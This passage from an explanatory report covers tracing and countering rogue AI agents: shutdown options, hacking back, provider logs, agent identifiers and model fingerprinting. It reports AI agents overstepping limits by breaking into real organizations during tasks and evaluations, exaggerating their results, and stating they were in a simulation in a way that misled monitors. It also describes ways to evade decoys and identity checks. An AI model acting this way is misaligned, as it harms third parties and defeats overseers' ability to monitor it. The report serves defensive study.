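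The AI might also keep running for a while. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, so that a network failure doesn't shut down legitimate users, but a rogue AI would get the same extra time. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a similar system, meant to control large training runs, that gives each chip a fixed amount of computation before it needs a new license. Running a finished model takes much less computation than training it, so an allowance chosen to limit training might let an agent work for a long time.

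Whoever held the licensing key would have enormous power over the world's computing. A thief could issue unlimited licenses, and someone who destroyed every copy could permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places and requiring several parties to approve each license.

No such system is ready to use against a rogue AI. Petrie's design would work only on future chips. Firmware updates might add licenses to existing ones, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes these as very unlikely to withstand a government trying to break them. According to Axios, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that proposed operating licenses in 2024, says countries would have to coordinate to get the mechanism into all cutting-edge chips. Foster plans to introduce a bill next year that would require licenses to operate advanced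 chips.

### Acting without a location

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organization RAND, examines three options that the United States could attempt quickly by itself if an AI had spread around the world and was about to cause a catastrophe. All three might work globally, and none requires knowing who is responsible or where the AI is.

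One way to shut down the computers an AI runs on is to detonate nuclear warheads high above the ground, producing electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics. Such a pulse can reach 50,000 volts per meter, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimeter piece of metal and destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, and data centers may be especially well shielded. The pulse could therefore wreck the power grid that people depend on without damaging the AI's chips. Each warhead would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometers, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 warheads. Other nuclear powers might well mistake the detonations for the start of a war.

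Another option is to shut down the internet, which Vermeer divides into three methods:

- **Withdrawing routes.** Large networks constantly tell one another which addresses they can reach. If the biggest ones all withdrew this information at once, most of the internet would become unreachable, but most of them are probably outside the United States.
- **Disabling domain names.** Twelve organizations run the root servers at the top of the domain name system, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. Saved copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could skip names altogether and use numerical addresses.
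- **Disconnecting cables and exchanges.** Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and the main groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Some would still get through by satellite and private links.

All three would cripple hospitals, banks and emergency services, but would only slow the AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. Existing copies would keep running, and people would have to hunt for them without the internet.

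The third option is to release other software against the AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needs, while a "hunter/killer AI" would search for copies of the AI and delete them. The hunter would at least have to recognize the AI, which takes some technical attribution. Vermeer thinks this kind of software is more likely to work than a pulse or an internet shutdown, but describes it as highly speculative. A hunter with enough freedom to beat a rogue AI might be impossible to control. Both kinds would also have to break into bystanders' computers.

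Vermeer doubts that any of the three would be reliable, and puts more weight on preventing such a crisis and planning with other countries beforehand. The study deliberately leaves out local measures, but says that cutting power to a group of data centers or a region would probably be better than a nuclear pulse if responders can identify specific targets.

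## Counter-attacks, and the bystanders they hit

In a counter-attack, often called hacking back, a defender acts on a computer outside its own network, without the owner's permission, because an attacker is using that computer. The broader term "active defense" also covers milder measures that stay inside the defender's network. Attacking the wrong machine may permanently destroy an innocent person's files, whereas blocking the wrong address stops some innocent traffic only until someone lifts the block.

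### From beacons to disabled servers

| Measure | How it works | Who suffers if the target is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Canary token or honeypot | A decoy password or decoy machine alerts the defender when someone uses it | Almost nobody |
| Beacon | A stolen file reports the address of the computer that opens it | Almost nobody, unless someone acts on the address |
| Covert access | The defender breaks into a machine to watch the attacker | The machine's owner, who loses privacy |
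| Remote clean-up | The defender orders malware on victims' computers to delete itself | Owners whose computers the command damages |
| Seizure | The defender takes over a domain name or server, normally with a court order | Everyone else who uses it |
| Disabling | The defender crashes a server or wipes its data | The server's owner and everyone who depends on it |

Covert access and disabling are plainly illegal for a private company acting alone in the United States, and an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that the company's employees could go to federal prison. *License to Hack*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, advises companies to review even their canary tokens and honeypots.

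### The last machine in the chain

The address in a victim's logs often belongs to a bystander, like Karen in Lin's example, because attackers work through other people's equipment. The Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet* describes how hackers working for a Beijing company infected more than 200,000 routers, cameras, video recorders and other devices in homes and offices. A victim who struck back at one of these devices would have broken a stranger's camera or router.

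The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face also passed through bystanders' systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, one bystander was a customer of the cloud company Modal. The customer's web application accepted requests without a password, and an agent exploited it to take full control of the customer's container (the isolated space where the customer's software ran). The agent then got into Hugging Face from there. Agents later used stolen credentials to connect the same application to Hugging Face's private network, which let them bypass some of Hugging Face's defenses.

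The application carried the name of the CyberGym benchmark, but according to Dubach, Hugging Face said on July 30 that an unknown third party had set it up. Anyone who trusted the name might have retaliated against CyberGym's developers.

The agents also kept stolen credentials and attack code in the outside storage account that later helped OpenAI link its investigation to Hugging Face's. Wiping the account could have destroyed that evidence along with the owner's files.

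Their command channel ran through public datasets on Hugging Face. A script on the compromised servers fetched a file of commands from a dataset every five seconds, ran any new ones and uploaded the results. If Hugging Face had automatically struck back at the source of the commands, it would have attacked its own website.

Agents could also use someone else's machine without breaking into it. In one case, they packed a small program into a very long web address and asked a public screenshot service to take a picture of the page. The service's browser ran the program, which requested data from other sites. The agents then read the answers in the picture. The sites' logs would presumably have shown the screenshot service as the visitor.

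Attacking any of these systems would have left the agents running on OpenAI's computers. During its investigation, Hugging Face found the best clue to their real location, the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server. That server was the agents' main route to the internet, so disabling it might have worked if Hugging Face could have reached it. But anyone who recognized the server as OpenAI's could have called OpenAI instead.

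### Microsoft and No-IP

In 2014 Microsoft named the people it suspected of spreading malware and still cut off well over a million bystanders, who were customers of a company called No-IP. No-IP gives a fixed name to a computer whose internet address keeps changing, so that customers can reach things like home cameras and small websites. Criminals were using it to control machines infected with two families of malware, Bladabindi and Jenxcus. Boscovich (2014), in *Microsoft takes on global cybercrime epidemic in tenth malware disruption*, says that Microsoft had detected the malware more than 7.4 million times in a year, and that 93% of the infections that used a service of this kind used No-IP.

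Microsoft sued a Kuwaiti man, an Algerian man, and the company that runs No-IP. It asked a federal court in Nevada for an emergency order without telling No-IP, and on June 30 it took control of 23 of No-IP's domains. Microsoft planned to send traffic for the malicious names to a sinkhole and let everything else through. But its servers couldn't handle No-IP's normal load of billions of queries a day, so legitimate names stopped working too.

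Microsoft had listed more than 18,400 malicious names, according to Krebs on Security (2014), but No-IP could find only a little over 2,000 of them still active. About four million names were offline the day after the seizure. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) reports 22,000 names on Microsoft's list, nearly five million names offline and 1.8 million customers cut off. The EFF, a digital rights group, compared the seizure to locking a whole shopping mall to shut down one mafia front, and put the share of legitimate visitors at 99.6%.

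A press release from No-IP (2014) describes how this affected two customers. One could no longer use his security cameras to check on his aging father. The other was a student whose newly published app stopped working and got bad reviews.

No-IP had all its domains back by July 3. In a settlement the following week, Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not knowingly been involved and blamed the outage on a "technical error." No-IP says an email to its abuse team would have been enough. Boscovich says No-IP had done too little despite many reports from security researchers. Both may be partly right, since No-IP had already banned many of the names on the list but had missed some active malware.

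The EFF thinks the plan could have worked if Microsoft had had enough capacity. Microsoft knew who owned the domains it was taking over and had named its suspects, but it underestimated how much legitimate traffic depended on those domains.

### Deleting PlugX

The clean-up of the spying tool PlugX was far more careful. Researchers at Sekoia, a French security company, had taken over its control address and could have ordered every infected machine that contacted them to delete the malware. But this would have meant running commands on strangers' computers in more than 170 countries. Instead, they gave their data to national authorities and let each country decide whether to disinfect its machines, as SecurityWeek reports. Aimé and Meslay called this "sovereign" disinfection.

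PlugX already contained a self-removal command, which, according to Courthouse News, made the program delete the files it had created, stop running and then delete itself. Sekoia built a website where officials could choose which networks in their country to clean. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports 59,475 clean-up commands sent to 5,539 addresses. That is almost 11 per address, perhaps because many machines shared an address or because infected USB drives kept reinfecting them.

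Before using the command in the United States, the FBI tested it and confirmed that it worked, did not disturb the computers' legitimate functions and did not collect anything from their owners' files. The Justice Department then obtained nine warrants between August 2024 and January 2025, and the operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. The agency gave owners no advance warning because the hackers might have adapted, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*. Owners learned of the operation afterward, when the agency notified them through their internet providers.

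The operation missed copies of the malware on USB drives that weren't plugged in at the time and on computers without an internet connection. It also depended on the malware having a reliable delete command, which an AI agent may not have.

The FBI's deletion of PlugX would have worked just as well if nobody had known who wrote it, though the Justice Department publicly blamed a group that the Chinese government had paid. The FBI had to know that the computers were in the United States, where a court could authorize the operation, and that the command was safe to run on them, but it didn't need to know each owner's name in advance.

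### US policy

American law has long barred companies from hacking back on their own, though some members of Congress have tried to change this. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, never reached a floor vote, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy. In August 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill to let the president issue letters of marque, the licenses governments once gave private ships to attack enemy vessels. Bloomberg Government's *New Trump Cyber Strategy Prompts Companies to Mull Legal Limits* reported in 2026 that Congress had not acted on the bill.

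The Trump administration at first said it did not want this either. In a March 2026 strategy, it promised to "unleash the private sector" against hostile networks, but WilmerHale's *Trump Administration Signals Greater Private Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026) concluded that the rules on hacking back had not changed. Thomas Lind, a White House cyber official, told European officials that the government was "not interested in fighting pirates with pirates," The Record reported.

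On August 12, President Trump signed the memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (White House, 2026). It creates a program in which vetted American companies can spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups, acting for the government and under its supervision. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review every operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to count as a use of force under international law. Companies may have to post a bond of at least $1 million, which they would lose if they broke their contract.

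*White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Cooper and Chertoff, 2026) describes this as closer to government contracting than to independent hacking back. That seems right, since a company that has just been attacked still can't retaliate on its own authority.

The memorandum allows some uncertainty about who the target is. The target can't be part of a foreign government or wholly directed by one, but officials are to assume that a group is independent unless "clear intelligence" shows otherwise. This makes it easier to approve operations in doubtful cases, where mistakes are more likely. Barnes & Thornburg's *White House Authorizes Private Sector to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* warns that mistaking a foreign government for a criminal group could have serious consequences for the company involved.

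If a company finds it has unintentionally targeted an American, or a computer in the United States or under an American's control, the memorandum also requires it to stop and report this immediately. This would help Karen, whose computer is in Arkansas. The memorandum doesn't mention innocent owners abroad, although it requires the program to respect the country's international obligations and has a classified annex that may cover these owners.

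Officials had until October 11 to write the program's procedures. On October 15, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the government was still moving to fill the leadership posts and had not settled how to pay companies or what legal protection to give them. Separately, Isenberg (2026) reports in *Senate FY27 NDAA Opens Door to Contractor Cyber Operations* that a Senate committee's defense bill includes a pilot that would let contractors carry out "cyber access operations" under the military's Cyber Command.

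The program is a poor fit for a suspected rogue AI. Its targets must be foreign groups, and an AI acting outside its operators' control may have no group behind it. If the program had existed in July, officials who knew the agents were OpenAI's could not have approved an operation against them under it, because the agents were running on an American company's systems. Officials who didn't know could have mistaken the agents for a foreign criminal group.

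### The argument over private counter-attacks

Supporters argue that the government can't keep up with online crime by itself. According to the memorandum, American companies have the "scale, speed, and capacity" to give the country an advantage. *President Trump Signs Memo Expanding Private Sector Role in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the White House cited $20.8 billion in reported losses for 2025. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also says that letting businesses help deter cybercrime will benefit all Americans (Geller, 2026, *National cyber director defends private-sector hacking program, urges focus on security basics*).

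Speed matters more when the attacker is an AI agent that can take over a network in five minutes. But a counter-attack that fast leaves almost no time to find out whose machine it will hit, and the White House program's written approvals would probably take much longer. A defender who needs to act within minutes can isolate a machine or cancel a credential instead.

Deterring attacks requires knowing more about who is responsible than disrupting them does. Disabling a criminal's server disrupts an attack whoever the criminal is, but it deters future attacks only if it harms the people deciding whether to attack again. When an agent attacks against its operator's wishes, it is hard to see what disabling a server would deter. The operator might supervise its agents more closely afterward, but a lawsuit or a fine could have the same effect without damaging anyone's computers.

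Opponents worry most about hitting the wrong target. An essay for Aspen Digital, part of the Aspen Institute think tank, argues that private retaliation "collapses on attribution," weakens the state's monopoly on force and gives adversaries an excuse to do the same. The essay began as an argument against letters of marque and calls the August memorandum a "workaround." According to Gizmodo's *Trump Admin Lets Loose the Cyber Pirates*, hacking back was already nicknamed the "worst idea in cybersecurity" by 2019, partly because perpetrators are so hard to identify accurately.

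Steptoe's *Private Sector Hackers* warns that operations against foreign criminals could also lead hostile governments that work with them to step up their own attacks, including on the companies taking part. Crowell & Moring adds that AI agents used in these operations are more likely to exceed what officials approved, and to do so at machine speed. This seems a serious risk after July, when OpenAI's agents went far beyond what anyone had asked of them.

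Bloomberg Government also lists disrupted investigations among the dangers. A private company may not know that the police are watching a server, and knocking it offline could end the surveillance and destroy the evidence. To prevent this, the memorandum requires federal agencies to coordinate before an operation, which is one advantage of government control compared with letting victims act alone.

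The objections about misdirected attacks and lost evidence seem decisive against victims striking back on their own, but they are weaker against operations like the PlugX clean-up, which a court had approved and the FBI had tested.

### What a counter-attacker has to know

A defender can block an address knowing only that the attack is coming from it, but has to know who owns the machine at that address and what else it does before attacking it. Even if the attacker owns the machine, other people may depend on it, or it may hold data stolen from victims who have no other copy.

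The defender doesn't always have to know who is responsible for the attack. If a criminal has rented a server and uses it only to control infected machines, disabling the server will interrupt the attack, whoever the criminal is. The White House program requires knowing more, because its targets must be foreign criminal groups, but that requirement is legal rather than technical.

The usual way to learn who controls a rented machine is to ask the company that rents it out. That company can normally also save the machine's contents for investigators and switch it off, without breaking into anything. In July, Modal could have stopped its customer's container, and Hugging Face could delete the datasets the agents were using. A counter-attack therefore makes most sense when the provider refuses to help, or when the attacker owns the machine and keeps it in a country whose police won't act.

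## Tracing activity to an account: what an AI provider can see

The provider of a hosted model records each request under a customer account, so it can trace an attack to an account and close that account, often without learning who the customer is.

### What the provider's records contain

An agent's software sends the results of its commands back to the provider so that the model can choose the next command. The provider's logs can therefore include the target's name, the stolen passwords and the model's notes on the attack, even though the provider can't watch the commands run on the victim's machine.

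| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | The target, the method and the operator's language | The user may lie about the purpose, and the model may report successes that never happened |
| Account and payment details | Accounts that share a payment method | The card or the whole account may be stolen |
| Network addresses | Accounts that connect from the same place | A proxy can hide the user's location and mix unrelated users together |
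| Timing | Accounts that one program runs together, or the operator's working hours | Many people keep the same hours |
| Request metadata (technical details sent with each request) | Links between accounts, and sometimes a particular person | An operator may be able to change or remove it |

### From one conversation to a cluster of accounts

Providers decide what to examine using classifiers, which are programs that scan conversations for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a conversation, investigators can look for other accounts with the same payment method, addresses, timing or prompts.

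Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes this process for a different kind of abuse. Three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model, Claude, and train their own models on them. One typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which looks harmless on its own but suspicious when tens of thousands of variations come from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests in a synchronized pattern, which suggested that someone was spreading one job across them.

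Anthropic then named the companies. It used request metadata to trace activity to specific researchers at DeepSeek and to match activity to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the timing of the requests with the company's public product plans.

A provider can close an account that breaks its rules without knowing who owns it, and it has to act only on its own service. To ban a cluster of accounts, it needs good evidence that they work together, which is operational attribution. If it makes a mistake, a legitimate customer loses access until the provider restores it.

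Knowing the organization can make the bans last longer, though. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replacing those it lost. In its September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, Anthropic says it now tries to attribute such accounts to an organization instead of banning them individually. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Investigators who know how an organization works can recognize it in the new accounts, even if they know it only by an invented label.

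Some of the accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A cluster of accounts may therefore belong to a reseller with several customers, and investigators who treat it as one attacker will blame some customers for what others did.

### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying campaign that it called GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it to target roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the operators broke into a handful of them.

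The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defenses. Their system also divided each attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. These tactics worked until the sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection. At its peak, the system made several requests per second, more than a person could type.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. The estimate seems to leave out the work of building the system. CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* reports that Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people did that work and called it the hardest part.

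Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that didn't work. This was a nuisance for the operators, and it also complicates tracing. If a model claims in a provider's logs to have broken into a bank, the provider may have to ask the bank whether it happened.

Over the ten days after it detected the campaign, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities. It publicly blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group in November, about two months after first noticing the campaign. Anthropic may have suspected China much earlier, but it didn't need to know who was behind the accounts to ban them for what they were doing.

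The report gives no evidence for the link to China, although The Stack quotes Anthropic as having "high confidence" in it. Klein told CyberScoop that the attackers' infrastructure and behavior overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state groups, and that the targets matched the likely goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he could not disclose.

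The overlaps with earlier groups could be strong evidence, but outsiders can't judge them without the details. The working hours are weak evidence, since an ordinary company or a criminal posing as a Chinese official would keep them too. The holiday narrows the possibilities a little more.

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no technical indicators and that existing tools could already detect the techniques it described. Toby Murray notes in the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that good incident reports usually give other defenders evidence to search for. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs. Other possible victims still had nothing to search for in their own networks. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited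 Anthropic for coming forward but wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up and how often people had to step in.

Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, asked why a Chinese state group would use a closely watched American model when it could use a private one. She suggested that the hackers wanted Anthropic to expose them, as a message to Washington. But perhaps the hackers chose Claude because it was better at the work. Chinese AI companies, which were not trying to be noticed, later opened thousands of fake accounts to get access to it.

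### Stolen keys and resellers

By 2026, attackers often used other people's accounts. Anthropic's September report, on cases from December 2025 to August 2026, lists "cover" among the benefits of a stolen API key.

One French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist searched public software packages for exposed keys and switched between the keys so that the attack requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. The 42 targets included European political parties, media organizations and think tanks, and the hacktivist broke into at least 14 of them. In another case, suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters stole a key during one break-in and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

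In these cases, the account details lead to another victim. The provider can still stop the attack by disabling the key. To learn more about the thief, it has to separate the thief's requests from the owner's.

What people type can reveal a lot about them even when the account doesn't. Anthropic investigated a group that targeted roughly 50 organizations and identified two of its members as undergraduates at a university in China's Hunan province. One was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a Chinese security company. But Anthropic warns that an attack's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is responsible, because AI lets one person do what used to take a skilled team.

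Outsiders sometimes supply evidence that the provider lacks. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped Anthropic off about a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic. The project's reporting also independently confirmed the identities of people involved.

Resellers can put several parties between the provider and the user. Anthropic says Moonshot used 5,380 fraudulent accounts to secretly forward its own customers' requests to Claude, including almost 300,000 in one ten-day period. The customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model. One of them, whom Anthropic considers likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance records about a particular person. Anthropic could see what this user was doing, but the user had never signed up with Anthropic. It could cut the user off from Claude by banning the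 accounts, but to learn the user's name it would probably need Moonshot's records or something the user had typed.

### Checking customers' identities

A provider can ask for a legal identity directly. Anthropic began requiring a government photo ID and a live selfie from some consumer accounts in April 2026, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. Anthropic accepts only original physical documents, and an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images. Signs that someone is reselling access or connecting from an unsupported country, such as China, Russia or Iran, can trigger a check, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail it.

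These checks probably do more to make replacement accounts harder to get than to identify attackers. A reseller with 20,000 accounts would need many documents and faces if Anthropic checked them all. But criminals know ways around such checks. A Russian-speaking criminal in the September report used automation to pass identity checks at exchanges and online marketplaces. The criminal also set up lookalike websites that relayed a real identity check to the victim, then took over the verified session once the victim had passed. Other companies ran these checks, but someone could try the same methods on an AI provider.

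Checking the identity of an account's owner doesn't stop someone else from using a stolen API key, and the person who passes the check may be acting for someone else. The check also requires honest customers to hand over a passport and a photo of their face. A provider can ban an account without knowing the owner's name, so the better argument for collecting names is that police may need them later.

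### Identifiers for agents

Only the provider and its contractor have the result of an identity check, so a victim learns nothing from even a reliable one. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes giving each instance of an AI system, such as a chat session, an identifier that others can use to look up information about that instance. Aircraft have identifiers of this kind, which distinguish one Boeing 747 from another.

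*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) explains how agent identifiers could help stop a harmful agent. An operating system numbers its running programs so that an administrator can restrict one of them, and identifiers could make it possible to target a single agent in the same way. They could also link sub-agents to the agent that created them. Ordinary access tokens can't do this, and they don't connect one agent's activity across different services.

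An identifier is useful to a victim only if it works outside the company that issued it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organization's systems, from global ones, which work anywhere on the internet. A global identifier could point to a local one, so the agent's home organization can confirm that the agent exists.

If the agents that attacked Hugging Face had carried global identifiers, Hugging Face might have contacted OpenAI on the first day. But the agents worked through other people's machines and used stolen credentials, so their traffic might still have carried no identifier, or someone else's. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges that attackers could steal identifiers, or use them to single out particular agents and their users. Identifiers seem most useful for an agent that causes harm by accident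 while following its operator's rules. A service could refuse agents without identifiers, but it would first have to tell those agents apart from people.

### A provider's own tests

The largest gap in what a provider can see may be in its own work. On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and, by July 24, had found six in which Claude models broke into a total of three real organizations.

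The tests asked Claude to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network and told it that it had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, the connection was open. The three incidents involved different models:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional one, in four separate runs. It took credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.
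- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. In about an hour, 15 systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's stolen credentials to get further into its systems.
- **An unreleased research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after realizing that the company was real.

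Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on July 23 and contacted the three organizations on July 27. It couldn't reach one of them at first, and the other two had not noticed the break-ins. Here the provider found the attacker in its own logs and then told the victims, whereas tracing usually starts with a victim.

The logs had been available for months. Representative Greg Casar (2026) complained in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest of the three incidents had gone undetected for about three months, and that nothing suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught it. Anthropic conceded in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring of internal agents had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company watched some high-risk tests live but generally used software to review only a sample of transcripts afterward.

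In August, while collecting transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, from January, that even the July search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public addresses, for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

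Reading the right transcript may not be enough either. Anthropic found that new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitors treated this as true. In July, Anthropic had said that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment. It later decided that it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs, and that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness. The logs showed within a day which models had broken in, but Anthropic needed weeks of experiments to revise its explanation of why.

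Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) warn in *AI Gone Rogue* that a company's findings could expose it to prosecution or lawsuits, so it may also hesitate to look.

### Models without a provider

No AI provider has logs of an open-weight model that an attacker runs privately. If the attacker rents the hardware, the cloud company may know who is paying for it but wouldn't normally see what the model is doing.

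Better monitoring by providers could push more attackers toward private models. Anthropic saw something similar when Zhipu, the company behind GLM-5.2, tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable. Safeguards hindered this, so Zhipu's staff switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards. Those models were still hosted, so their providers had records of the activity. If an attacker switches to a private model, investigators have only the traces they can find outside it, such as commands, files and network traffic on the victims' machines.

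## Identifying the model and developer from outside

Victims and outside researchers don't have a provider's logs, but they can often work out which model an agent uses, and sometimes which company runs it. If a vendor hosts the model, a victim who knows its name knows whom to ask for help. The name doesn't identify the user, though, and a victim can make repairs without it. Hugging Face did so in July despite guessing wrong about the model.

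### Fingerprints

A model's fingerprint is a pattern in what it writes or does that distinguishes it from other models. One way to find such patterns is to ask questions that have no right answer. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) asked models 20 times each to pick a color of the rainbow. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose red every time, and GPT-5.6-Luna chose blue every time. How well a question distinguishes models depends heavily on its wording. When asked for the most iconic animal of Africa, all four models tested always chose the lion. When asked for any African animal, GPT-5.6-Luna always chose the giraffe, Claude-Sonnet-5 usually chose the elephant, Gemini-3.7-Flash usually chose the zebra, and only Kimi-K2.6 stayed with the lion.

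To identify an unknown model, a tester first records how often each candidate gives each answer to a set of questions. Suppose that on each of two questions, model A gives a certain answer 95% of the time and model B gives it 10% of the time. Model A would give both answers about 90% of the time (0.95²) and model B 1% of the time (0.1²), so if an agent gives both, the evidence favors A by about 90 to one. With ten questions, Yan and colleagues picked the right model out of 25 in 99.0% of cases. They also tested seven models inside four popular agent programs and, with 30 answers, identified the model correctly 99.7% of the time.

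In one scenario, a malicious website quizzes a visiting agent to find out which attacks will work on it. The website disguises the quiz as a CAPTCHA, the kind of test that visitors must pass before a page loads. A victim could use the same quiz against an attacker, but only where the attacker would expect one. An intruder who already controls a server has no reason to answer questions.

Other methods only observe what the model does. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) told 14 models apart by what browser agents did on a web page, with an F1 score (which counts both missed and false identifications) of up to 96%. A system called Trace used the commands that hacking agents typed on a decoy server to identify the right model family in 98% of sessions, but *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) points out that the test covered seven models, one from each family, in a single scenario.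 *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) instead identifies the models inside coding agents by giving them special tasks. A victim usually can't do this because the attacker chooses the tasks.

Investigators can also try to link two incidents without naming the model. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) treats an agent as a model combined with a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. A "detective" agent talks to each suspect and checks whether two conversations came from the same combination. A match would be operational attribution because it would suggest that one operator was behind both incidents, though two operators could have copied the same prompt. This method would require the attacking agents to hold a conversation.

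### Decoys that ask for a name

In 2024, researchers began putting prompt injections in decoy servers. The injected text instructs any language model that reads it to reveal itself. An ordinary attack program can't understand such a request, so a reply suggests that the visitor is a language model, though it may not show which one. Pasquini and colleagues tried this on five models in 30 runs. The agents sent 27 replies but never gave their own names. They also recognized the request as a prompt injection, and many told their operators that the server was a trap.

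The researchers had more success when they made the question look like part of a normal procedure. One of their decoys poses as a server that holds access keys for electrical substations. To open a session, a visiting program has to state which model it uses. It then has to write several short documents, such as a log entry and a plan for undoing the change, before it gets the fake keys. In a comparison using the same five models, the agents correctly stated their model in 14 of 15 runs.

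The agents also gave many false names. In the main evaluation of 15 models, only about half the names were true. Agents often gave the names of retired models, and agents running on 13 of the 15 models claimed at least once to be an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One agent running on Grok 4.6 sent 41 different names in a single run. The researchers therefore ignored retired models and obvious placeholders and took the first name that remained, which was right in 89% of runs.

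When an agent gives no usable name, the researchers compare sequences of two to five characters in its writing with those in samples from known models. In the main evaluation, this method identified the right model only about half the time, with accuracy ranging from 21% for GLM-5.3 to 81% for Grok 4.6. When the researchers checked for a name first and compared writing only if there was no usable name, they identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs, even without earlier samples from the same kind of task or the same harness (the program that gives a model its tools and runs its commands).

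An attacker who knows about this can tell the agent to lie about which model it is. When the researchers did so with six models, the accuracy of the declared names fell from 95% to 8%, while the writing comparison's fell only from 81% to 77%. That is encouraging, but the test used one kind of task, and the researchers already had samples from all six models. They suggest trusting a declared name only if they have writing samples from that model, which raised accuracy against the lying agents to 79%. But all the false names in the test belonged to models outside their collection. An attacker who picked a model inside it would pass this check and could cast suspicion on another company. It would probably be safer to compare the name with the writing every time and treat a mismatch as a warning.

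The harness also leaves traces. One decoy takes 150 seconds to answer a request and records whether and when the agent disconnects first, because harnesses have different time limits. It also leaks several fake credentials. Some harnesses hide part of a credential before the model sees it, so the form the agent tries to use is another clue. Pasquini and colleagues correctly identified which of four harnesses was in use in 92% of runs. An operator could change these settings or write a new harness.

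Decoys work only on attackers that visit them without recognizing them. In one earlier experiment, a hacking agent with instructions for spotting decoys correctly identified 97% of the open-source ones, compared with 19% without the instructions. Still, the first small deployment of the new decoys has recorded real attacks, including one by DeepSeek-V4.1 in a harness the researchers had not tested. The model was identifiable because it gave its name. Some other decoys counter-attack by trying to take over the attacking agent's machine, which puts bystanders at risk.

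### Watermarks
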